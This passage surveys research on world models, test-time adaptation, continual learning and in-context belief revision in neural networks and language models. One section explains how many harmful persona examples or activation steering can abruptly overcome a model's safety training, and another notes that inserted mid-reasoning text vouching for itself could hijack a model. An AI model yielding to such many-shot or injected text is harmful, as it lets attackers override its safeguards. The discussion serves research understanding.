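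A neural network's training and design limit its concepts, even though it contains no list of permitted ones. If every floor in the training data stood still, a separate signal for the floor's speed would never have improved a prediction, so training was unlikely to produce one. The network's design determines which information reaches it and in what form.

### Orbits without gravity

Accurate predictions are a poor guide to whether a network has a concept. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the orbits of planets as ellipses and could predict their positions almost perfectly. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on the masses of the planet and the sun and on the distance r between them:

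F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network learns anything like this force from positions alone. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

They then trained copies of the network briefly on small sets of examples from a new task and examined how the copies extrapolated, a method they call an *inductive bias probe*. A network that had learned to represent the masses, relative positions and velocities should give the same answer in two cases where those quantities match. This network often gave different answers for nearly identical cases and similar answers for very different ones.

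The researchers also retrained the network to predict the force and used a program to find the formula that best fitted its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out the distance and one of the masses. A simple reference method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time, so the examples contained enough information.

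Networks trained on the board game Othello learned a partial model of the game. When researchers retrained them to reconstruct the board, they often made errors that did not change the set of legal moves, which was all their original training had required them to get right. That training still helped with new tasks. For example, a transformer judged which side had more pieces with 96% accuracy when it had the original training and 75% when it did not.

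*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the orbit failure to design choices. The 2025 network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, and nothing in the input indicated that symbol 3,000 lies next to symbol 3,001. Its internal map of space was too distorted to give the reliable distances it needed to compute the force. Liu and colleagues instead used ordinary numbers as input and added noise during training so that the networks learned to cope with their own small errors.

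The number of past positions then decided what a network learned. Networks with 100 past positions represented the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two past positions, the force was almost perfect (0.999) and the ellipse less so. Two positions are enough because, over a short interval Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + a(Δt)²

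where a is the acceleration due to gravity. A network that sees so little of the path cannot simply continue a curve, so computing something close to a is the natural solution.

The ellipse-fitting networks predicted better over long stretches, so anyone choosing by accuracy alone would have picked networks that had not learned a precise force. If the sun suddenly lost half its mass, a force-based model could keep predicting the orbit after one number was corrected, while an ellipse fitted to a hundred earlier positions would describe an orbit that no longer existed. Liu and colleagues speculate that force-based models would work better outside their training data.

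### Detours through Manhattan

The network's design determined which concept it formed in the orbit experiments, but the training data mattered most in the taxi experiments. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* used a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments. One network learned from 2.9 million shortest routes and another from 91 million random walks. Both received only a start, a destination and a list of turns. For pairs of places that were not in its training data, the shortest-route network found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

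The table gives the share of rides that remained valid as random detours became more frequent.

| Turns replaced | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest routes | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Trained on random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

Random walks constantly show what lies beyond a wrong turn, which shortest routes rarely do, yet even the network trained on random walks seemed to have a faulty map. When the researchers drew the streets that its routes implied, the drawing contained impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. Correct routes with random errors added at the same rate gave a much cleaner drawing, which suggested that the fault was more than occasional slips. Two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination should also allow the same continuations, but the network scored only 0.50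 out of 1 on a test of this consistency.

Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes from this consistency test. The network had represented the shared intersection correctly in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. The failures came later, on long or unusual continuations, where the network stopped tracking its position correctly, as it had on severe detours. This reply is convincing for the random-walk network.

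The original criticism is better supported for the shortest-route network. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read off only 12.7% of its intersections, compared with nearly all in the random-walk network. The figure depends on the method, since the 2024 study used a different one and identified the current intersection in 91% of cases. The training task matters as well as the routes. When a smaller random-walk network also learned to predict its own next internal state, the share of street connections the researchers could recover rose from 82% to 95%.

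### Is there one model to correct?

These studies support two rival accounts of what large networks contain. Vafa and colleagues suspect a patchwork of rules, each good enough for its own task. The other account is that large networks hold usable models of the world but sometimes fail to apply them. The random-walk taxi network fits this second account well, and Beckmann and colleagues cite similar findings for networks trained on Othello, chess and mazes. The experiment with baking temperatures also favours the second account, because a false temperature affected the model's estimate of a maintenance budget, which would be unlikely if the model stored each fact in isolation.

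Either account can explain good performance on familiar tasks, but they predict different effects from a correction. If a network relies on one internal model, changing that model at one point should change every behaviour that depends on it, even on tasks that were not in training. If the network is a patchwork, the change should affect only cases close to the corrected one.

Beckmann and colleagues came close to this test when they changed the network's internal signal for the taxi's position to that of another intersection beside its destination. The network chose the right turn for the new position in 93% of 200 trials, compared with 8% when they substituted a random intersection. This changed the taxi's position on the network's internal map, but not the map itself. A more decisive experiment would close one street on that map and check whether only the routes through that street changed.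 For orbits, the equivalent would be to take the networks from which Liu and colleagues could read the force and test them on the new tasks that the 2025 network failed. The networks may not use the force in those tasks, even if researchers can read it out.

There is little evidence of this kind about general-purpose language models. Vafa and colleagues gave three of them, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the paths of planets in five simulated solar systems. For each system, they supplied ten values of the force without saying what they measured, and asked for the rest. Most predictions were poor. The models' training text included plenty of physics, so they probably had the concept of gravity but failed to apply it to unlabelled numbers. However, the test was small, and newer models have replaced all three. Games with unfamiliar rules now test the same ability more broadly.

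## What happens when the weights are updated during a task?

Engineers usually edit a fact in a network, or retrain it on new documents, between tasks. Test-time adaptation updates the weights during the task, so a delivery robot whose wheels slip on a wet road could correct its predictions within a few metres. Most systems do not work this way, and the forum post *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* (2026) reports that none of the leading language models could learn by updating its weights while in use.

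### Obstacles to learning on the job

One obstacle is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. The toy network with three bridges showed the cause, since correcting one crossing time disturbed another. Training on one task after another repeats such side effects over many steps. If the old examples no longer appear, no error signal corrects the old predictions.

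Researchers measure the loss by testing a system on every earlier task after each new one. If R(i, k) is its accuracy on task k after it has learned i tasks, and there are K tasks in all, then

backward transfer = average of R(K, k) − R(k, k) over the tasks k = 1 to K − 1

Suppose a system learns three tasks, and by the end its accuracy has fallen from 80% to 50% on the first and from 70% to 60% on the second. Its backward transfer, the average of these two changes, is −20 points.

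A network can also suffer *loss of plasticity*, a decline in its ability to learn. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with image recognition and reinforcement learning in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. Under standard methods, their networks gradually became worse at learning until they did no better than a shallow network, one with few layers. Language models can also lose plasticity. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model with 8 billion parameters, first on mathematics and then on checking claims that require several pieces of evidence. Its accuracy on the second task dropped to about 0% within 40 training steps and stayed there until the experiment ended at step 400. A model without the mathematics training learned the second task.

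Another difficulty is that the observations a system makes during a task are few and resemble each other. A training set usually mixes examples from many places, but a robot crossing a wet market square may record a hundred similar images of the same cobbles. Updating the weights to fit those images might make the network predict that the robot will slip on every road in town.

Finally, the system often lacks a trustworthy signal of what it should have done. The robot can compare where its wheels took it with its prediction, but it can't observe how long the other road would have taken or measure whether the parcel was worth delivering first. A chatbot may receive even less information, since a user who leaves after an answer may be satisfied or may have given up.

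### A correction after every move

Predicting the next observation at least provides a reliable target, because the next observation always arrives. Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *AdaJEPA*, used this in a planner that, like V-JEPA 2-AC, works towards a goal image by model predictive control. Many of their tests take place in a simulation where a disc pushes a block across a surface. AdaJEPA adds a learning step to the usual cycle:

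1. Plan: search for the actions whose predicted result comes closest to the goal image.
2. Execute the first part of the plan and record the new image.
3. Adapt: compare the prediction with the new image and change some weights by one gradient step, a small change in the direction that reduces the error fastest.
4. Replan with the changed weights.

The error that the third step reduces is

L = (1/n) Σ ‖f(zᵢ, uᵢ) − sg(zᵢ₊₁)‖²

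where zᵢ is the encoded image before a move, uᵢ the encoded action, f the predictor and zᵢ₊₁ the encoded image after the move. The sum covers the latest n moves, up to five. The symbol sg stands for "stop-gradient", which means that the update treats the new image's encoding as a fixed target. Otherwise the encoder could reduce the error by giving every image the same encoding. In practice, removing this safeguard made little difference when the update was limited to a few layers.

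A model with a single weight w shows what one step does. It predicts that a push of strength a moves the block wa centimetres, and training has set w to 10. On a rougher table, a push of strength 1 moves the block only 6 centimetres. The squared error is (10 − 6)² = 16, and its gradient is 2 × (10 − 6) = 8. With a learning rate of 0.25, the step lowers w from 10 to 8. After a second push with the same result, another step lowers w to 7. To move the block 24 centimetres, the planner would have chosen a total push of 2.4 before the updates, but now chooses about 3.4. The correct value is 4, so the plan has improved even though the model is still inaccurate.

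In its standard form, AdaJEPA updates only the last block of the predictor and the last stage of the encoder. This added 0.01 to 0.03 seconds to each round of planning on the models that Wang and colleagues timed. The system restores the original weights after each episode. This prevents forgetting from building up, but the system must adapt to the same rough table again in the next episode.

In a test with seven shapes of block, models trained on four of them completed 36% of tasks with the other three when frozen and 52% when they adapted. The gain was larger on the four training shapes, from 51% to 81%. Adaptation could also replace a lot of training data. A model trained on 1,000 recordings of one shape reached 61% on that shape when it adapted, compared with 54% for a frozen model trained on 64,000 recordings of four shapes.

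AdaJEPA also helped in mazes with unfamiliar layouts. With one of the two planners tested, the frozen model, trained on 25 layouts, reached the goal in 53% of episodes in five new layouts. Adapting the usual layers raised this to 66%, and adapting the predictor's first block instead of its last raised it to 79%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first block can better adjust to which cells connect. Updating the predictor alone was less effective for blurred or noisy images, because the fault lay partly in the encoder. The best layers to change therefore depend on what has gone wrong, which the system does not identify itself.

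The method brought only modest gains when the researchers changed the colour of either the movable block or the fixed T-shaped marker on the table to red. The model probably used colour to tell the two apart, and a few gradient steps did not give it another way to do so. When the researchers converted the model's predictions back into pictures, a red block often appeared grey, as in training, and an unseen shape often appeared as a similar familiar one. These pictures are only suggestive, because the decoder that produced them was also trained only on the original colours and shapes.

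### When accurate predictions hide a mistake

A system that learns only from the results of its own actions may never discover a better action. Suppose the delivery robot's model correctly predicts that the old bridge takes 12 minutes, but predicts 20 minutes for a new bridge that takes 8. The robot takes the old bridge every day and arrives in 12 minutes. Its prediction error is 0, so the gradient is 0 and its 20-minute estimate for the new bridge never changes.

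Mete, Kalathil and Kumar (2026), in *Adapt for Planning, Not Just Prediction*, address this problem with a method called OpTTA, short for optimistic test-time adaptation. It keeps AdaJEPA's cycle and adds a second term to the error:

L = L(pred) + αL(plan)

The first term is AdaJEPA's prediction error. The second is the average predicted distance from the goal over the 200 candidate plans in the last round of the planner's search. A planner normally reduces this distance by changing the actions, but OpTTA keeps the actions fixed and changes the predictor's weights, so the model predicts that the same actions will lead closer to the goal.

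In the bridge example, such optimism would push both estimates down. Each trip over the old bridge would pull its estimate back towards 12 minutes, but the new bridge's estimate of 20 would keep falling because no observation would support it. Once it fell below 12, the robot would try the new bridge and discover that it takes 8 minutes. If the new bridge did take 20, the robot would waste a trip and then raise its estimate again. The idea goes back to a 1982 method in adaptive control, the branch of engineering that deals with self-adjusting controllers.

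Too much optimism would make the model inconsistent with its observations, so the software adjusts the weight α at each step. It scales the gradient of the planning term to √(k/30) times the gradient of the prediction term, where k counts the rounds of replanning from 0 to 29. The planning term therefore has no effect on the first update, and its gradient reaches about 71% of the prediction term's halfway through.

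Mete and colleagues compared the methods on simulated pushing, reaching and navigation tasks. The table gives the percentage of episodes completed in five of their settings when only the predictor could change.

| Change from training | Frozen | AdaJEPA | OpTTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| New block shapes | 34.7 | 55.2 | 58.3 |
| One object recoloured red | 38.1 | 40.8 | 55.2 |
| Distorted images, reaching task | 52.8 | 60.3 | 70.8 |
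| Different mass or damping in a maze | 85.6 | 87.6 | 89.2 |
| Distorted images, TwoRoom | 61.0 | 57.6 | 57.2 |

Over eight settings of this kind, OpTTA improved on the frozen model by an average of 13.5 points and AdaJEPA by 6.9. When the encoder could also change, the average gains over seven settings were 13.5 points for OpTTA and 7.5 for AdaJEPA. A separate group ran this comparison and found that AdaJEPA's gain on new shapes was similar to the one first reported.

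Optimism seems to cause the improvement. When the researchers reversed the sign of the planning term, making the model pessimistic, success in a pushing task with darkened images fell to 32.7%, below AdaJEPA's 44.7%. The explanation that OpTTA corrects predictions about untried actions has less support. In the reaching task, its model was more accurate than AdaJEPA's at predicting a successful path that the agent had never taken, but in the pushing task the two were about equally accurate.

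Both methods lowered success on TwoRoom, a navigation task, with distorted images and with normal ones. With normal images, success fell from 93.6% to 93.2% with AdaJEPA and to 91.2% with OpTTA. Mete and colleagues do not identify the cause, so designers would have to test each task before relying on either method. Optimism did not solve the hardest colour change either. With a red block, success rose only from 16% to 18%, and it fell slightly when the encoder could also change.

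### Language models with changing weights

Language models can store a lesson in more places than a robot's predictor can, including in their prompts. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) therefore classifies methods by when the system changes, where it stores what it has learned and what drives the update. *Continual learning* is the general term for learning from a succession of tasks or data. It once referred mainly to updating weights without forgetting, but the survey applies it to the whole life of a model and the software around it.

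Some designs update certain weights, called *fast weights*, while the model reads. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) describes fast weights as parameters that a system updates on only the most relevant data, while slow weights come from training on all the data. Titans, a Google design from late 2024, has a memory network that changes its own weights when the input is surprising. Its successor, Hope, has several blocks that change at different rates, so some adapt to the current passage and others retain older material.

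According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, the developers of Hope built its memory into an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and taught it Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with little written material. The model lost most of its ability in Manchu once Kalamang was added when it used ordinary in-context learning, but with three levels of memory it did almost as well as when it learned one language alone. After additional training, Hope also answered questions about texts of 10 million tokens with more than 90% accuracy.

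These results come from fairly small models. The forum post points out that larger services save computation by processing many users' requests together with the same weights, which no longer works if each user's copy has changed. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lists computational inefficiency among the barriers, along with designs that do not fit existing models and poorly chosen objectives for the fast weights.

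A broader comparison suggests that no current method handles every kind of change. In July 2026, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, tested eight methods from four families on the same small language model, Qwen3-8B:

- Prompt-based methods leave the weights alone. GEPA repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best, while ACE maintains a written playbook.
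- Supervised methods train on correct answers. One of them, SDFT, also pulls the model towards the outputs of its own previous version, which helps to preserve old skills.
- Reinforcement methods train on scores. GRPO generates a group of answers and reinforces those that score above the group's average. SDPO learns from pairs of better and worse answers.
- Compression methods store material in a small trained memory, as Cartridges does, or in temporary weight changes, as in-place test-time training does.

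For new subject areas, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about finance, then about biology. With GEPA, the model's finance score improved by almost 40% but lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. SDFT was the only method that finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels. Scores hardly improved with the compression methods.

Individual facts required a different kind of learning, which the researchers tested using facts that had changed in Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026 and facts that had stayed the same. GEPA learned the largest number of changed facts, but its score on unchanged ones fell from 0.32 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO learned some new facts without such a drop.

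Much of that apparent damage came from how the test was designed and scored. Harrington and colleagues repeated the experiment after removing changes that only affected formatting, and they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers. SDFT then left the unchanged facts intact, but it still failed to learn the changed ones. GRPO and SDPO did best, but even they learned few of the new facts, scoring about 0.22 on the latest facts compared with 0.17 for the original model.

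The methods ranked differently again when the data were noisy and changed slowly. The model had to predict from companies' annual reports for 2015 to 2020 whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. SDFT's accuracy on later years rose to about 62%, while GRPO and both prompt-based methods got worse. GRPO depends on reliable scores, but a share price can rise for reasons unrelated to the report. Part of SDFT's lead over guessing may be luck, because there were only 50 test reports per year.

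In the last experiment, an agent's own actions changed its surroundings. For example, it had to create an email label, rename it and apply it to a message. A playbook of lessons from earlier attempts raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success rate on three-step tasks from 32.4% to 46.5%. Training the smaller model on a stronger agent's successful attempts raised its success rate from 0 to 40%, but it reached only 6.7% on ten-step tasks.

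| What changed | More successful | Less successful |
|---|---|---|
| Subject area | SDFT | Prompt-based and compression methods |
| Individual facts | GRPO | SDFT and compression methods |
| Slow trends in noisy data | SDFT and Cartridges | GRPO and prompt-based methods |
| Surroundings, through the agent's actions | Playbook and supervised training, the two methods tried | None compared |

A larger model might produce a different order. Most of these updates were also short retraining sessions rather than adaptation during a task. For the methods that train all the weights, a typical stage used 500 examples and took up to an hour on eight powerful processors. The researchers supplied the correct answers or scores, which a deployed assistant would often lack.

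### Fast notes and slow weights

If a system can learn quickly through prompts and retain skills in its weights, it might benefit from using both. Tiwari and colleagues tested this combination in *Learning, Fast and Slow* with a method called Fast-Slow Training, which treats prompts as the fast part and weights as the slow part. In each cycle, GEPA revises a set of four or eight prompts, using written criticism of the model's recent attempts. Reinforcement learning then updates the weights six times while the model works with those prompts.

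The written criticism can contain far more information than a score. In one experiment, the model had to find a path between two points in a network and almost never succeeded at first. Because nearly every score was 0, ordinary reinforcement learning made little progress for about 250 steps. The criticism showed where each path had failed, and the combined method began to earn rewards after about 50 steps.

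On three larger tasks, Tiwari and colleagues found that the combined method matched reinforcement learning alone in 1.4 to 3 times fewer training steps. Its eventual accuracy, estimated from fitted curves, also seemed higher: 47.4% against 43.0% for predicting the output of code, 49.2% against 46.4% for mathematics, and 25.0% against 17.3% for checking claims.

The weights changed less because the prompts held some of the lessons. This seems to have protected the model's plasticity. After Fast-Slow Training on mathematics, the model could learn to check claims nearly as well as one without that earlier training, whereas reinforcement learning alone reduced its accuracy to about 0%. In another experiment, the task changed every 200 steps without a restart. During the second stage, accuracy on the code task rose from 18.5% to 39.8% with Fast-Slow Training but peaked at 21.1% with reinforcement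 learning alone.

The contributions of the weights and the prompts varied by task. In claim checking, the trained weights alone reached 11.6%, the revised prompts alone reached 10.6%, and the two together reached 21.2%. In mathematics, nearly all the gain came from the weights. Fast-Slow Training therefore makes retraining less demanding but still necessary, since even its fast part, prompt revision, depends on repeated attempts that a person or program can score.

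### Adjustment or reframing?

AdaJEPA and OpTTA change a world model during a task, so a learned model that makes wrong predictions does not always need retraining. But most of the evidence concerns adjustments within a familiar kind of task. AdaJEPA gained about twice as much on familiar shapes as on new ones, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the range of the original training limits how much adaptation can achieve. The best evidence for a deeper change comes from the new mazes, where the walls were arranged differently. Yet the model had already been trained on 25 mazes with walls in different places. In Ying and colleagues' terms, it needed a new local picture, Ω₁, but not new general knowledge. Hope's two languages are a similar case, since its Llama model had already learned other languages.

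The warehouse robot on the conveyor belt would be a harder test. Its model has no variable for the floor's speed, but a few gradient steps might still add a constant drift to every prediction. The error would shrink while the robot stayed on the belt, and an observer might conclude that it had understood that the floor was moving. But after leaving the belt, the robot would keep predicting drift until updates from new errors removed the correction. A person who realised that the floor was moving would expect drift on the belt and none beside it. To check for this difference, researchers could let a model adapt on one part of the belt and then test its predictions for other parts and for the ground nearby. Neither AdaJEPA nor OpTTA has been tested this way.

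Changing the goal is even harder, because a wrong goal need not cause any prediction error. If the delivery robot predicts that it will pass the injured cyclist and reach the house in nine moves, and it does, AdaJEPA's loss is 0. OpTTA wouldn't help either, because its additional term takes the goal image as given and shifts the model's predictions toward reaching it. Reinforcement learning could teach the robot to stop, but only if someone had already decided that stopping deserved a higher score.

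## How far can a language model revise its beliefs and goals without retraining?

A delivery agent built on a language model may use in-context learning to act on a new priority, such as stopping for injured people, as soon as a dispatcher types it. How far this ability extends depends on how strongly the new text affects the model's behavior compared with its trained weights and the text already in the context window.

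### How text changes behaviour while the weights stay fixed

If the agent's log contains "red label, back door; blue label, front door; red label, back door" and the next parcel has a red label, a language model will usually continue with "back door", even though its training text did not contain that rule.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, trace this ability to the coherence of training documents. A document usually keeps to one subject, so a model that infers the subject from the opening lines predicts the rest better. When the same model reads a prompt, it infers the hidden rule or topic that the examples share, known as a *latent concept*, and answers accordingly:

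p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | c) p(c | prompt)

The sum covers every concept c that the model acquired in training, weighted by how probable the prompt makes it. On this account, a prompt selects among existing concepts and can't add one that training gave zero probability, as with the moving floor in the warehouse. Xie and colleagues tested the idea on a small artificial dataset with hidden concepts built in. Transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, both learned in context after training on it. As in large models, the results depended on the order of the examples. *The Bayesian Reflex* (2026) proposes a stricter check that compares a transformer's output with practically exact Bayesian predictions for small problems.

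A different account describes what happens inside the network. In each block of a transformer, an attention part gathers information from earlier tokens and passes it to the feed-forward part. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show that adding context has the same effect on such a block as removing the context and slightly changing the feed-forward weights. Let a be what attention passes on without the context, a + Δ what it passes on with the context, and W the weights that receive it. Then

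W(a + Δ) = (W + ΔW)a, where ΔW = (WΔ)aᵀ / (aᵀa)

For example, a layer might have weights 2 and 1. Without the log, attention passes it 1 and 0, so it outputs 2. With the log, attention passes it 1 and 1, so it outputs 3. Weights of 3 and 1 would also have produced 3 from the original input.

The change ΔW has the same form as an edit by ROME, the fact-editing method, but without the matrix C that protects other facts. ROME's edit stays in the weights, while a context only has the effect of a weight change, and that effect differs for each token and disappears when the text leaves the context window. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the result to deeper blocks and more realistic designs, and checks it on simple regression tasks.

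The two accounts are compatible, but only the Bayesian one offers a reason why in-context learning tends to improve predictions, because the equation holds whether the context is helpful or misleading. The Bayesian account can also be used to predict how much evidence a model needs before it abandons a trained expectation.

### How much evidence overcomes a trained expectation?

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat a model's behaviour as a contest between a concept c and its opposite. Their formula gives the logarithm of the odds in favour of c after N examples that support it:

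log odds = b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the starting point that training left in the weights, and a negative b means the model initially favours the opposite. The constant γ sets the strength of the evidence, and α, between 0 and 1, makes each example count for less than the one before. The probability of c is 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds)).

Suppose training has led the agent to put the odds against a bridge that lifts with the tide at about 400 to 1, so b = −6. Each log entry that fits the tide counts as one example, and the illustrative values of γ and α are 1.5 and 0.5. The table also includes a stronger expectation that bridges stay where they are, with b = −12.

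| Log entries that fit the tide | Probability of a lifting bridge, b = −6 | Probability of a lifting bridge, b = −12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | below 0.1% |
| 4 | 5% | below 0.1% |
| 16 | 50% | 0.2% |
| 36 | 95% | 5% |
| 64 | 99.8% | 50% |
| 100 | above 99.9% | 95% |

The probability barely moves at first, then rises quickly and levels off. It reaches 50% at N = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)), which is 4² = 16 entries for the weaker expectation and 8² = 64 for the stronger one, so doubling b quadruples the number of entries needed.

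Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on behaviour that developers had trained models to avoid. They showed Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples in which a user asked an assistant whether it would make a certain statement, and the assistant answered as a psychopath or a narcissist might. They measured how likely the model was to answer the next question in the same way. Across five such characters, the formula's predictions for data not used to fit it had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour. It also predicted the point at which the model switched to answering in character, with a correlation of 0.97. The larger Llama-3.1-70B followed the same curve but needed only a few examples.

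In another task, the model judged financial news with the meanings of "positive", "neutral" and "negative" swapped. It needed many more examples to adopt the new meanings, though the formula still fitted well.

The researchers could also shift b directly with *activation steering*, which adds a fixed pattern to the network's internal activity. If steering added 3 to the log odds in the bridge example, the even point would drop from 16 entries to 4. A small change near that point can reverse a model's behaviour, so a long series of harmful examples can suddenly overcome its safety training.

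The evidence comes from open models released in 2024, and the formula describes their average behaviour when all the examples agree. It accounts for the number of examples but not for explanations. The passer-by's one sentence about the tide might change the model's beliefs as much as fifty log entries would, or very little if the model treats it as unreliable.

### Stored knowledge and familiar solutions

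One obstacle is that the text a model is given can conflict with what it already knows. *Inverse IFEval* (2025), a set of 1,012 questions in Chinese and English, tests this in a category called counterfactual answering. In English, Claude 4 Opus scored 85%, o3 82% and GPT-5 77%, but the category has only 54 English questions, so differences of a few points are weak evidence that one model is better than another. Models that answered without first reasoning at length did worse. The larger Qwen3 model scored 52% in its direct version and 69% in its reasoning version, and a smaller one scored 46% and 72%.

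A related failure occurs when a problem resembles a famous one but differs in an important detail. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) altered 84 mathematics problems and 80 puzzles so that the familiar solution no longer worked. In one version of Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle, the pair is permanently infertile, so the population never grows. A reasoning model rejected that reading as trivial, treated the infertility as temporary and produced the usual sequence. Another puzzle stated that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, and a model treated the statement as a typing error.

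Jang and colleagues distinguished between misreading a condition in a problem and overriding it. They had another language model judge, from the first 15 paragraphs of reasoning, whether the condition had been read correctly. On altered problems from the AIME, an American school competition, QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, read the condition correctly in 82% of attempts, and Qwen2.5-32B, which does not reason at length, did so in 76%. In those attempts, QwQ reached the right answer 49% of the time and Qwen2.5 59%. A second set of problems gave a similar gap, 48% against 56%. The margins of error overlap, so the results suggest but do not establish that the reasoning model did worse after reading the condition correctly.

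The researchers compared each paragraph of the models' reasoning with the solutions to the original and altered problems. Accuracy hardly fell when up to about 40% of paragraphs were closer to the original solution, but dropped sharply beyond that. In failed attempts by reasoning models, the share of such paragraphs grew as the reasoning went on.

Reasoning at length helped in *Inverse IFEval* and seems to have hurt here. Both results are plausible, because longer reasoning gives a model more chances both to apply an unusual condition and to return to a familiar method. Longer reasoning probably helps most when the model uses the condition at every step.

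Models make the same kind of error on everyday problems, failing to apply relevant knowledge they have. In *BrainBench* (2026), they averaged 40% on questions with an unstated physical constraint, such as whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. The right answer is to drive because the car has to be there, even though walking is the usual advice for a short distance.

Psychologists call the habit of applying a known solution where another is needed the *Einstellung effect*. *MedEinst* (2026) tests for it with medical cases in which one piece of evidence should change the diagnosis. An analysis of DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and QwQ-32B found that models fail in different ways:

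- Some never mention the decisive evidence in their reasoning.
- Some mention it but still choose the most common diagnosis without testing it properly.
- More advanced models, such as GPT-5, sometimes invent a mechanism that makes the evidence fit the wrong diagnosis.

A harness that lists every finding before the diagnosis might prevent the first failure. It would do little to stop the model from inventing mechanisms, because in those cases the model has already explained the evidence away.

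### Beliefs that harden during reasoning

Reasoning can also strengthen a belief without any new evidence. *Martingale Score* (2025) measures this with a rule of Bayesian reasoning called the martingale property:

E[later belief | present belief] = present belief

If the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that the bridge is open, further thought may raise the figure to 90% or lower it to 50%, but the average change should be zero. If the agent could expect to finish at 80%, it should have said 80% already. The method therefore tests whether a model's initial belief predicts which way that belief will move. A model shows *belief entrenchment* when it regularly becomes more confident in whatever it first favoured.

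The study found entrenchment across a wide range of models, including GPT-4o and Llama 4, with different prompts and when models debated. These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may differ. Entrenchment makes high confidence after long reasoning a poor sign that a model has weighed the alternatives. For example, an agent that begins with the wrong explanation for a closed bridge may become more committed to it as it reasons. The final answer can still be right, though, and a model that begins too cautiously may be right to grow surer.

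### A correction in the middle of a problem

So far the unusual information was present from the start. In operation it often arrives when the work is half done. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, simulated this with mathematics and programming problems:

1. They altered a condition in a problem, such as the value of a variable, or withheld part of a programming task's specification.
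2. They let a model reason about this version and stopped it at a set point between 10% and 90% of its usual reasoning length.
3. They inserted a correction that restored the original problem, and the model continued to an answer.

Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the correction came late, even though the models had instructions to expect such updates. The models almost never produced the original answers when given the altered problems without a correction, so they were not simply recalling those answers.

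When the correction arrived 30% of the way through, roughly 80% of the resulting errors involved what the researchers call *self-doubt*, in which the model treats the correction as possibly wrong and continues with the old condition. In one programming task, the correction said that a jury's scores ran from 1 to y instead of from 0 to y. The model went back to the original statement, identified the contradiction and began to reason about which version was correct.

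The models lost less accuracy when the researchers followed the correction with a few sentences, written as if by the model, saying that it had verified the source and now needed to update its reasoning. This addition eliminated the loss on two easier sets of mathematics problems but only reduced it on AIME problems and on programming, where Qwen3 remained especially prone to losing accuracy. With the addition, GPT-OSS-20B maintained its accuracy in programming wherever the correction came, and used at most 10% more reasoning than on an uninterrupted problem.

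The model had some reason to doubt itself, because the correction appeared in the middle of its own reasoning and contradicted the user's original message. A model that accepts any such text is easy to hijack. The remedy works by vouching for the source, but an attacker who could insert text could insert the same assurance. Corrections might therefore be more useful if the harness could authenticate them independently.

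Asking for a faster answer caused a different failure. Some models stopped reasoning almost immediately, and accuracy on hard problems fell by up to 30%. The main tests used open models from 2025, because the makers of closed models do not let outsiders interrupt the reasoning. The researchers could run only an imperfect substitute for the test on GPT-5.4-Mini, a newer closed model.

### When the user of an agent changes the request

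An agent that has already acted must also deal with the effects of its earlier actions. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 165 tasks on copies of websites such as a shop, a forum and a map. The user interrupts after the agent has taken 60% of the steps it would have taken on the initial request. The user's message adds a requirement, corrects a mistake or withdraws a detail, and the agent needs it to complete the intended task correctly.

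After a message added one requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 55% of the tasks within 30 further actions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 44%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 38%. Three open models completed between 23% and 30%. Most successes came within about ten actions of the message. When the user corrected a mistake, Opus's success rate passed 50% within about 15 actions. Most models almost never succeeded without the correction.

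Successful agents usually built on their earlier work instead of starting again. On tasks that Opus completed only because of the added requirement, it took about two fewer actions than in the run without it. Failures used more tokens, with Haiku producing about 2,600 extra on tasks that it failed both with and without the new information.

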